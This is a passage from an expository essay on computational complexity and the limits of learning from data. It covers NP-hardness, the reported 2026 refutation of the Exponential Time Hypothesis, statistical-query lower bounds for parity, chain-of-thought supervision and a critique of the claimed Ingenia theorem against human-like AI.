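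These results show that this problem can be solved on real maps with many cities, even though it is NP-hard. Nobody could plan a near-perfect tour of 1.9 million cities by hand. But people designed these programs specifically for this problem, so the results are evidence of what machines can do, not of what they can learn from data.

### Speed, and a limit that people share

Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, such as how fast a computer runs. How much these matter depends on the comparison. A person who checks one candidate every ten seconds can check every setting of 10 variables in about three hours. A computer that checks a billion a second could handle 43 variables in the same time, a large gain. But a second computer, a million times as fast as the first, would add only about 20 more, because 2^20 is about a million. Naam's intuition about diminishing returns is therefore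 right for exhaustive search when successive machines are compared, but wrong for methods that take polynomial time. If the time grows as n^2, the faster computer can handle inputs 1,000 times as large.

A limit from complexity theory would also apply to people. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, plausibly including human brains. Aaronson added that robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb better than ours to defeat humanity. This is a serious problem for Myhrvold's argument, which requires people to keep an advantage over machines. It is less of a problem for Naam, who can agree that the limit is universal and argue that it will keep any AI from getting far ahead.

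Naam's argument then depends on small advantages having small effects, which is often untrue in competition. Gwern gives the example of chess, where the rating of the best program in 2016, Komodo, implied an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game is an independent win or loss, that gives Komodo a 99.8% chance of winning a best-of-five match. An AI could also do better than the 70% in Naam's calculation by copying itself, since the copy would be 100% as intelligent as the original.

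### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean only that no polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT. Some method might still solve it in, say, 2^√n steps, which for 10,000 variables would be 2^100 instead of 2^10,000. A sceptic who argues that large problems are hopeless needs a stronger assumption.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi supplied one in 1999. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The strong version (SETH) concerned k-SAT, in which clauses can have up to k parts. It held that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm takes only 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so the advantage over exhaustive search shrinks to nothing as k grows. Both seemed reasonable given the track record. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, told students that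 after more than fifty years the best algorithms barely improved on brute force in the worst case.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved that ETH is false. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Finding better algorithms for hard problems is the kind of work Myhrvold thought would remain for people.

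The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For every positive constant c, however small, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Its running time can still grow much faster than any polynomial. Both companies' algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

OpenAI's bound, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is

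(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where n is the number of variables and m the number of clauses. The O in each exponent hides a constant. The table below compares the bound with older ones for 1,000 variables, setting the constant in the second exponent to 1, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring polynomial factors. The 1985 figure is for the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, uses as an example of an early improvement. The 1.307^n record, for a method that makes random choices, comes from *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems.

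| Method | Steps for n variables | Steps for 1,000 variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive search | 2^n | 10^301 |
| Monien–Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618^n | 10^209 |
| Record before October 2026 | 1.307^n | 10^116 |
| OpenAI's bound, with the constant set to 1 | 2^(n log log n / √log n) | 10^316 |
| A polynomial method, for comparison | n^3 | 10^9 |

At this size the new bound is worse than exhaustive search. With the same constant, it would overtake the old record only at about 10^168 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The real threshold is even higher: in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

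Later proofs have been simpler. Shiva Kintali published one within a day or so of OpenAI's announcement. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released a self-contained 18-page proof in November, using their own main ideas and a lot of help from ChatGPT. Simpler proofs may make practical improvements easier to find, but a simpler proof doesn't necessarily give a faster algorithm. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside his field to see immediate consequences. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted ETH, thought the result could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas.

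### What lost its support

The larger immediate effect is on theory. Researchers had derived many results of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard", and those derivations no longer establish anything. Fortnow's posts mention several:

- Finding k people in a network who all know each other. Checking every group of k takes about n^k steps, and under ETH no method could do substantially better.
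- Finding two perpendicular vectors among n, for vectors with somewhat more than log n coordinates. Under SETH, no method could be much faster than comparing all n^2 pairs.
- Calculating the edit distance between two texts, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. Under SETH, the standard method, which takes about n^2 steps, was close to the best possible.

Fortnow stresses that the conclusions could still be true. But they now need another proof before anyone can cite them as a limit on AI.

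The refutation also doesn't give a fast method for every NP-hard problem. The best exact algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities in the worst case, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A straightforward translation uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position on the route, so 100 cities become at least 10,000 variables, and a subexponential algorithm on that many variables can easily be slower than an exponential one on 100 cities.

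### P versus NP

ETH was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so P ≠ NP can still be true without it. NP-hardness therefore means what it did before, but a sceptic can no longer say that NP-hard problems in general require exponential time.

Another result from 2026 did establish a limit. In November an internal Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture, which NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes as the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a 2-by-2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Large determinants can be computed efficiently, but Claude proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

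The proof does not settle whether P equals NP, and it covers only exact calculation. If none of the numbers in the table are negative, a randomized polynomial-time method can approximate the permanent as closely as one likes.

### When even a good approximation is hard

Approximation doesn't always get around NP-hardness. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a network in which every node must receive one of k labels. Each link has a rule that matches every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labelling satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find, because choosing a label for one node determines the labels of the others through the links, and a different first label can be tried if there is a conflict.

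The difficulty starts when a few rules have to be broken. The conjecture is that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from networks in which hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that the problem can be extremely hard "even if you're willing to settle for a poor approximation".

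OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of a conjecture on October 6, 2026. The main consequence, Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, is that for a whole range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She noted that OpenAI also had proofs of the main applications that don't rely on the conjecture.

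One of these applications is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard technique first solves an easier problem. Instead of assigning each node to a group, it gives each node a direction in a high-dimensional space and makes linked nodes point as far apart as possible. Then it slices the space in half at random, and the nodes on each side form a group. On average, this cuts at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links. Guaranteeing 88% on every network has now been proved NP-hard.

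In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow listed both SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture among assumptions that nobody could be completely sure of but that researchers were unlikely to disprove soon. Ten years later, the two October results show that SETH is false and the Unique Games Conjecture is true. They remove the basis for any argument for limits on AI that relied on SETH, and strengthen arguments that relied on the hardness of close approximation.

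But 87.8% is a guarantee for the worst network, and the same technique often does much better on others. The travelling salesman problem shows how much the type of input can matter. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, even guaranteeing a tour at most 100 times as long as the best one is NP-hard. If the cities are points on a flat map and the distances are straight lines, polynomial-time methods can guarantee a tour within 1% of the best, or any other percentage above zero. On a map, two cities that are both close to a third must be close to each other, and an algorithm can use that to discard most routes without checking them.

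## Patterns that provably defeat statistical learning

NP-hardness limits how fast a machine can solve a stated problem. Learning has its own limits. Mathematicians have proved that statistics, if defined as learning only from averages, can't find certain short, simple rules in any practical time, although another method finds them in under a second.

### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998) made this meaning precise in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*. In the statistical query model, the learner asks what share of all labelled examples have some property, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is 1", but never sees an individual example. An oracle, an imaginary source of answers, returns a number that may be off by up to a tolerance τ (tau), which the learner chooses. Learning is efficient only if both the number of queries and 1/τ grow polynomially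 with the size of the input. The condition on τ is needed because estimating a share to within τ from real data takes roughly 1/τ² examples. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples, and a tolerance of 2^-100 requires about 10^60.

An n-gram model needs only statistical queries, but so do many methods that find a general rule and apply it to new cases. Kearns showed that statistical queries were enough for practically every class of rules that anyone then knew how to learn efficiently. Statistical queries also cope well with errors in the data, because wrong labels shift an average in a predictable way. If a random 10% of labels are wrong and 58% of the labels in the data are 1, the true share of 1s, p, satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58, so p is 60%.

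### Why averages miss parity

Parity is the notable exception. Suppose each input is a row of n random bits, and somebody has secretly chosen some of the positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out which positions were chosen. With 300 bits there are 2^300 possible rules, about 2 × 10^90.

Any two of these rules are uncorrelated, meaning they agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the rule that uses bits 1, 2 and 3 disagrees with the rule that uses bits 1 and 2 whenever bit 3 is 1, which is half the time. In general, two rules disagree when an odd number of the bits used by only one of them are 1, which is also true of half of all inputs. A guess that is right about 299 of the 300 positions therefore predicts labels no better than a coin flip, so the learner can't tell that it is close.

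The same fact limits what any query can reveal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the intuition that a query can't correlate strongly with many parity rules at once. Because the rules are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squares of a query's correlations with them add up to at most 1, much as in Pythagoras's theorem. So at most 1/τ² rules can have a correlation above τ with the query. For all the others, the oracle can give the same answer within the tolerance. If τ is 2^-100, at most 2^200 of the 2^300 rules have a correlation that high, so each answer may rule out no more than one rule in 2^100.

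Kearns proved that no efficient learner can learn parity from statistical queries. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) extended the result to any class that contains d nearly uncorrelated rules, where d is at least 16. If every query has a tolerance of at least 1/d^(1/3), the learner needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to get its error rate below 1/2 − 1/d³, which is barely better than guessing. For 300-bit parity, d is 2^300, so the learner needs at least 2^99 queries, about 6 × 10^29, unless it gets answers with a tolerance below 2^-100. At a billion queries a second, that would take 20 trillion years.

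This bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, because it concerns how much information the answers contain, not how long the learner computes. It would still hold if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted.

The limit also applies to decision trees, which look more ordinary than parity. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions, and one with 1,024 end points can compute the parity of any ten bits. There are about 3 × 10^23 ways to choose ten bits from 1,024. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives a more general form of the bound, (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. With d = 3 × 10^23 and answers accurate to τ = 0.001, a learner would need more than 10^17 queries to learn all such trees. The difficulty depends heavily on how many bits matter. For k relevant bits out of n, the work required grows roughly as n to a power proportional to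 k, according to *Approximate resilience, monotonicity, and the complexity of agnostic learning* (2014). Three hidden bits out of 300 allow only about 4.5 million rules, which a computer can check one by one.

A preference for simple rules, the usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, doesn't help with long parities. A parity rule on 300 input bits takes only 300 bits to write down, which is about as simple as we can expect a rule with 300 inputs to be.

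### Solving for the hidden bits

The examples almost certainly contain enough information to identify the rule. Each one eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so after 310 examples the expected number left is less than 2^300 × 2^-310, or about 0.001.

Finding the right rule among 2^300 doesn't require exhaustive search either. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, does it directly. Take three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the positions that the hidden rule uses and 0 for the others. Each example then gives an equation:

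- The input 110 has the label 1, so s₁ + s₂ is odd.
- The input 011 has the label 1, so s₂ + s₃ is odd.
- The input 111 has the label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even.

The first and third equations together show that s₃ is 1. Then s₂ must be 0 and s₁ must be 1, so the rule uses bits 1 and 3. For 300 bits, the method takes on the order of 300^3, or 27 million, elementary steps.

Gaussian elimination succeeds because it combines individual examples, which a learner that receives only averages cannot do. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out that lower bounds of this kind limit running time, not sample complexity.

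Gaussian elimination fails, however, if some of the labels are wrong. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman calculate that if a fraction η of labels are wrong, a sum of s labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2. With 10% of labels wrong, a sum of 20 is correct only 50.6% of the time, and Gaussian elimination on 300 bits usually adds many more than that. Their algorithm collects 2^O(n/log n) examples and looks for small groups whose sum isolates a single bit. It takes about as many steps, which is only slightly better than trying every rule. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) still gives this as the best known running time.

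Some programs can quickly learn parity from noiseless data, but learners that use only averages cannot. When the data is noisy, no fast method of any kind is known, and Reyzin reports that researchers widely believe none exists. Noisy parity is therefore no evidence that statistical learners lack an ability that other machines, or people, have.

### Whether gradient descent is stuck with averages

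Gradient descent closely resembles a statistical query algorithm, because the direction of each step is an average over a batch of examples, calculated with limited precision. A 2017 theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which Kim and Suzuki build on in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), shows why this is a problem for parity. If the possible rules are uncorrelated, the gradient's variance across target rules is at most F²/|H|, where |H| is the number of rules and F is a limit on how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For 300 bits, the typical difference is at most about F × 2^-150, so the gradient is practically the same whichever parity rule produced the labels.

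Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a limit on gradient descent and a way to avoid it. The limit applies when each step averages over the whole distribution of examples and includes a tiny amount of random noise. For large enough n, a network of polynomial size that takes fewer than 2^(n/10) such steps can't learn parity even to an accuracy of 50% plus 2^(−n/10). The theorem also requires caps on step size and gradient size, but within those caps no architecture or choice of starting parameters helps.

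Stochastic gradient descent with one example per step avoids this limit. Abbe and Sandon proved that it can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. They choose the starting parameters, without using the hidden rule, so that the network works like a small computer with some of the parameters as its memory. Each update records information from the current example, and the network then carries out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Nobody trains real networks like this, but the construction shows that any proof that gradient descent on neural networks can never learn parity needs extra assumptions about how the training works.

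Real training usually averages over batches of intermediate size. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the result depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ (rho) in the gradient. Changing one example changes a batch average by about 1/b, so information about individual examples can survive only if the rounding is finer than that. When b is less than 1/(8ρ), gradient descent can still imitate any learning algorithm that uses examples. When b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², it is no more powerful than statistical queries. If a computer rounds gradients to multiples of 1/1,024, gradient descent can imitate any such algorithm with batches of fewer than 128 examples, but it is no more powerful than statistical queries with batches of many millions.

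These results describe what networks could achieve with the best possible starting parameters. Engineers normally start from random parameters, and for those Abbe and Sandon only conjecture that networks cannot learn long parities. Experiments are needed to determine how ordinary networks handle parity.

The theorems also don't establish how much these limits matter for natural data. They assume that all inputs are equally likely and that the target could be any parity rule. If each bit were 1 only 10% of the time, two rules that differ in one position would agree on 90% of inputs, so a learner could at least tell when it was close to the right rule. More importantly, no theorem shows that recognising a face or continuing a sentence requires computing anything like the parity of 150 hidden bits.

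### Training a network with three nodes

Another theorem applies to any method of searching for parameters. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that training a network with two hidden nodes and one output node is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Training here means finding parameters that reproduce every label in a given training set. Abbe and colleagues note that the problem stays NP-hard even if a network of exactly this shape produced the labels, which guarantees that a perfect solution exists.

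If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method, including gradient descent, can train even this tiny network perfectly on every possible training set. This is a worst-case result about exact fits, and it may not apply to the training sets people collect.

The theorem also fixes the size of the network. Modern networks often have many more parameters than training examples, and Abbe and colleagues point out that many different parameter settings will then fit the data perfectly. Most of those settings would generalise very badly, and the theorem doesn't help explain how gradient descent finds the ones that generalise well.

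### Rules that would break encryption

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found a limit that applies to every efficient learner, including those that examine examples one by one. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, sums up their result: a method that could learn circuits in general would break cryptography. (A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations, and any fast program can be turned into one.)

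Public-key encryption shows how the argument works. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can encrypt a million random bits and use each encrypted bit as a training input, with the original bit as its label. The rule that connects inputs to labels is decryption with the secret key, which is a short, fast program. A learner that could learn every fast program from examples would learn this one too, and the attacker could then read other people's messages.

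If secure encryption exists, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, some rules are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. A learner can at best treat such data as random, as Fortnow proves for the output of a cryptographic random-number generator.

The cryptographic limit is the most general of the limits, so it gives little support to the claim that statistics in particular is inadequate. Neither people nor neural networks can work out a secret key from examples. The limit also doesn't directly show that natural data is hard to learn from. Cryptographers try to remove every usable pattern from encrypted messages, and nobody has shown that the regularities in weather or speech are similarly hidden.

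### Parity with the steps shown

Parity becomes learnable when the training data include intermediate results as well as final answers. If the hidden rule is the parity of 32 out of 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose those bits. But each example could also include the parities of 16 pairs of the chosen bits, then the parities of 8 pairs of those results, and so on up to the final answer. That makes 31 results, each of which is the parity of just two input bits or two earlier results.

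To learn to compute the last result, the learner must find the right pair of numbers among 94 earlier ones, which form 4,371 pairs. The steps replace one choice among 10^18 rules with 31 choices, each among at most 4,371 pairs. The learner can also test each pair separately, because the right pair predicts the result every time and a wrong pair only half the time. A statistical query with a tolerance of 0.1 is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. The learner still uses only averages, but the steps let it find the right pairs from them.

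Kim and Suzuki report that Wies and colleagues proved a version of this in 2023 for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. Kim and Suzuki proved it for a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind today's language models. Their model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier position contributes to the next output, start out equal. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results when predicting the next one, a technique called teacher forcing.

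Gradient terms for a wrong pair mostly cancel out over the examples, while those for the right pair add up. With d input bits, the signal is on the order of 1/d² at the two correct positions and smaller everywhere else. A single large update concentrates the attention weights on the correct positions for all the intermediate results at once. This requires somewhat more than d² examples. After training, the network generates the intermediate results and the answer by itself.

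Kim and Suzuki designed the network with a built-in operation that turns two bits into their parity, so it only had to learn which positions to combine. Their matching proof that training on answers alone fails is somewhat pessimistic, because it allows the small errors in the gradient to be as misleading as possible, while real rounding errors are not chosen to mislead.

They also ran a less idealised experiment with 100,000 examples of 64 bits and smaller training steps. With 32 hidden bits, the network that trained only on final answers never did better than guessing, while a network trained with teacher forcing solved the problem. A network that had to build on its own intermediate results during training became unstable, because early mistakes spoiled the later results that depended on them. After the researchers added a filter that blocked each level until the one below it was producing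 useful results, this network learned the levels one after another and succeeded.

A sceptic could object that somebody who already knows the hidden positions has to write out the steps. That is true of these experiments, and it means that they don't show a network discovering a long parity rule from scratch. Two papers from 2026 relax the requirement in different ways:

- *Easier problems instead of written steps.* In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model first learns the parity of a few bits, then of one more bit, and so on. At each stage it creates an internal signal that it can reuse at the next stage, so nobody has to supply the steps as text. It still needs the right series of easier problems, and the theoretical analysis assumes that the signal from each stage is perfect.
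- *Steps during training only.* *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) starts with written steps and removes them in stages, one for each level of the calculation. For 32 hidden bits that makes five stages. The finished network calculates each level in one of its layers and gives the answer directly.

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* describes an algorithm that learns noisy parity from the intermediate steps of several teachers, using close to the smallest possible number of examples. There is no known efficient way to learn noisy parity from final answers alone.

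Language models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and they may need more steps than any training example contained. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies when these longer chains work, using a simple model and a problem other than parity. Each task was to fit a linear formula to some data points, and the training examples showed successive improvements by gradient descent. The model learned to produce the next estimate from the current one, and Takanami and Pehlevan then ran it for more steps than the training examples showed.

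With enough training data, the model learned exact gradient descent and could continue the steps correctly. If each task has at least as many data points as the formula has coefficients, this requires (M/D)(K − 1) > 1, where M is the number of training tasks, D the number of coefficients and K the number of steps shown per task. The result is for very large D, but as an illustration, a formula with 100 coefficients would need more than 100 tasks with two steps each, or more than 10 tasks with eleven steps each.

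With less data, the error sometimes stayed bounded and sometimes grew quadratically or exponentially with the number of steps. When each task had few data points, training on more steps could at first make long runs worse, and the runs became stable only when the number of training steps was increased further.

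## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Long parities and decryption with a secret key are hard to learn from examples, but they have little to do with how people normally behave. Some cognitive scientists say they have proved that human behaviour is also too hard to learn this way. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) state that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia.

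They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a human-like program could exist. They claim that nobody can find one by learning from data in any practical amount of time, and that an AI system built in the next few decades is therefore astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

### An engineer with perfect data

Dr. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from a probability distribution D. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

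Her program can be at most K bits long. K represents the memory she has available, and she can buy more.

The program also doesn't have to be very good. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. Ingenia succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), her method finds a program A of at most K bits for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

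The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is how often it would do so by picking behaviours at random. δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d when n is large.

For example, suppose situations are 1,000 bits long and each allows two behaviours, one of them human-like. Guessing is right half the time. If ε(n) is 1/n² and δ(n) is 1/n, Ingenia needs a program that is right 50.0001% of the time, and only one training attempt in a thousand has to produce one. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such a weak requirement because any stricter one would be at least as hard to meet.

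### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to human cognition. The solver receives a number k and a way to draw examples, each consisting of n bits and a yes/no label. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the label correctly every time.
2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)). (This δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the δ(n) above.)

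The solver has to say which of the two cases holds. With 1,000 bits and δ = 1/2, the limit in the second case is about 50.00000003%, so either a perfect program exists or the best available one is right barely more than half the time.

In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, settling a question that Ko raised in 1991. The proof converts other NP problems into this one by a procedure that makes random choices, so a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, an assumption written as NP ⊄ BPP, but nobody has proved it. The Ingenia theorem depends on the same assumption.

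### The reduction

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method that always met her goal. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the n-bit inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method on examples from the given source. Repeat this many times, so that there are many candidate programs.
3. Test each candidate on fresh examples and keep the one with the highest score.
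4. If that program does non-negligibly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's goal is achievable, so each run succeeds with probability at least δ(n). If that probability is one in a thousand, the chance that 10,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 22,000. If the second case holds, no program of the permitted length can pass the test, except through bad luck in the sampling.

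The testing also takes polynomial time. Telling 50.0001% apart from 50% takes on the order of 10^12 examples, but that number grows only as n^4. The whole procedure therefore runs in polynomial time if Ingenia's method does. Perfect-vs-Chance has no polynomial-time solution (assuming NP ⊄ BPP), so her method can't exist.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues draw very broad conclusions from this. They infer that real AI systems "necessarily fail to solve the intractable learning problem", because engineers build them with methods that finish in a practical amount of time. In their view, these systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard, make errors that "cannot be contained to be small", and will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say that anyone who finds one convincing hasn't tested it critically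 enough.

They extend this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, arguing that each must already handle an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could model every part and combine the parts efficiently, they would have an efficient way to model the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues also dispute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can call a search's success inevitable without a tractable procedure that provably finds its object. That is a very demanding standard. Nobody has proved that the SAT solvers used to schedule satellites will handle the next schedule quickly, yet people reasonably rely on them. But the paper is right on the narrower point that nobody has proved machine learning must lead to human-level AI.

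### Two meanings of D

Michael Guerzhoy, whose classification of sceptical arguments appeared in the first section, makes the main objection. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024; "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence), he points out that D has two meanings in the proof. In Ingenia's problem, as first introduced, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, as long as a computer can sample from it efficiently.

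The reduction needs the second meaning. Step 2 runs Ingenia's method on data that no human produced, and a method that works on human behaviour could fail completely on such data. The appendix of the original paper therefore requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof can be valid, but it then proves only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable rule. Computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s, including the encryption argument in the previous section.

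Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The mathematics does not refer to people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" and prove in the same way that learning to classify them is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. One could object that it succeeded despite the intractability, perhaps because the photographs were few or simple enough, so Guerzhoy adds an undoubtedly easy task, learning to tell images with an average brightness below 128 (on a scale from 0 to 255) from brighter ones. The argument would "prove" that this is intractable too.

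The mistake is like calling a particular 3-SAT formula hard because 3-SAT is NP-hard. The theorem doesn't establish whether human behaviour is an easy case or a hard one, so it doesn't show that existing systems must fail.

Van Rooij and colleagues also present their result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low standard for success. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder, by requiring a method that can handle any distribution. Their result can be a lower limit only if her task is easier overall than the real one, which they haven't shown.

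Some of the same researchers had drawn a more careful conclusion from a very similar theorem. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) imagined a Dr. Conjectura, who has error-free observations of how a system behaves in various situations and wants to explain them in at most K symbols, so that the explanation is short enough to publish. They proved that finding such an explanation is intractable in general, although checking a proposed one is tractable. Without the length limit, finding one can even be uncomputable. They concluded that there is no "fixed, general procedure" for producing good explanations of cognition, but not that every explanation a cognitive scientist produces must be a decoy. The equivalent conclusion for AI would be that no general method can learn to imitate every possible system, which is compatible with learning to imitate people.

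### The role of the size limit

The limit K also matters more than it might seem. In the first case of Hirahara's theorem, the perfect program computes a parity rule. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, which recovers hidden parities from noiseless examples, easily finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether that rule can be compressed into a short enough program.

A parity rule on n bits takes about n bits to write down. If Ingenia's program could be that long, she could run Gaussian elimination, write down the result and easily pass her test. So in the cases that make the problem hard, K must be smaller than about n, and her entire program must be shorter than the description of a single situation.

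Real systems are nowhere near this limit. A language model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. A situation described in 100,000 words of plain text takes up roughly 5 million bits, so the program is more than 200,000 times as long as the description. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia to buy more memory, which would solve her problem in these particular cases.

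Dropping the size limit wouldn't make every rule learnable. The encryption argument applies to learners that can output any efficient program, but it needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (Applebaum, Barak and Xiao) shows that several standard kinds of reduction cannot derive the hardness of learning for such learners from P ≠ NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think is very unlikely. A version of the Ingenia theorem for programs of realistic size would therefore probably have to rest on cryptography, and it would still be about arbitrary distributions.

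### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy considers several ways to connect the theorem to people. The most direct would be to show that human behaviour specifically is hard to learn. That requires a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour, and nobody has one.

Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, so one can't avoid the definition by arguing that people are so versatile that their behaviour is almost arbitrary. Photographs of the world have regularities at every scale, and people who play chess mostly make legal moves. The theorem's only restriction on D is that a computer can sample from it efficiently, which allows even a distribution in which people routinely talk in ungrammatical strings of symbols.

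A more promising idea is to look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms produce outputs from which it is infeasible to work out the rule. Somebody could encrypt messages by hand, for instance. Guerzhoy has three replies:

- People have limited working memory, so they would need pen and paper for any long calculation. If the data include what they write down, the rule may become much easier to learn, as it does for parity when the examples show the intermediate steps.
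- If the data leave out the written steps or the secret key, learning may well be impossible, but only because somebody removed the necessary information. This would not be an interesting fact about human cognition.
- People may carry out only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. If the training data contain computer code for those algorithms, a learner doesn't have to work them out from inputs and outputs.

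The low bar makes this repair even harder. Ingenia's program is scored on its average over all situations. Suppose that 99% of human behaviour were as unpredictable as encrypted text and that people nearly always did one obvious thing in the other 1%, such as saying "hello" when somebody says "hello". A program that learned the obvious responses and guessed elsewhere would beat chance by almost one percentage point. Ingenia's task would be intractable on human data only if the share of human behaviour that a machine can feasibly learn to predict were negligible. The low bar strengthens the theorem about arbitrary distributions, but makes the corresponding claim about people very hard to believe.

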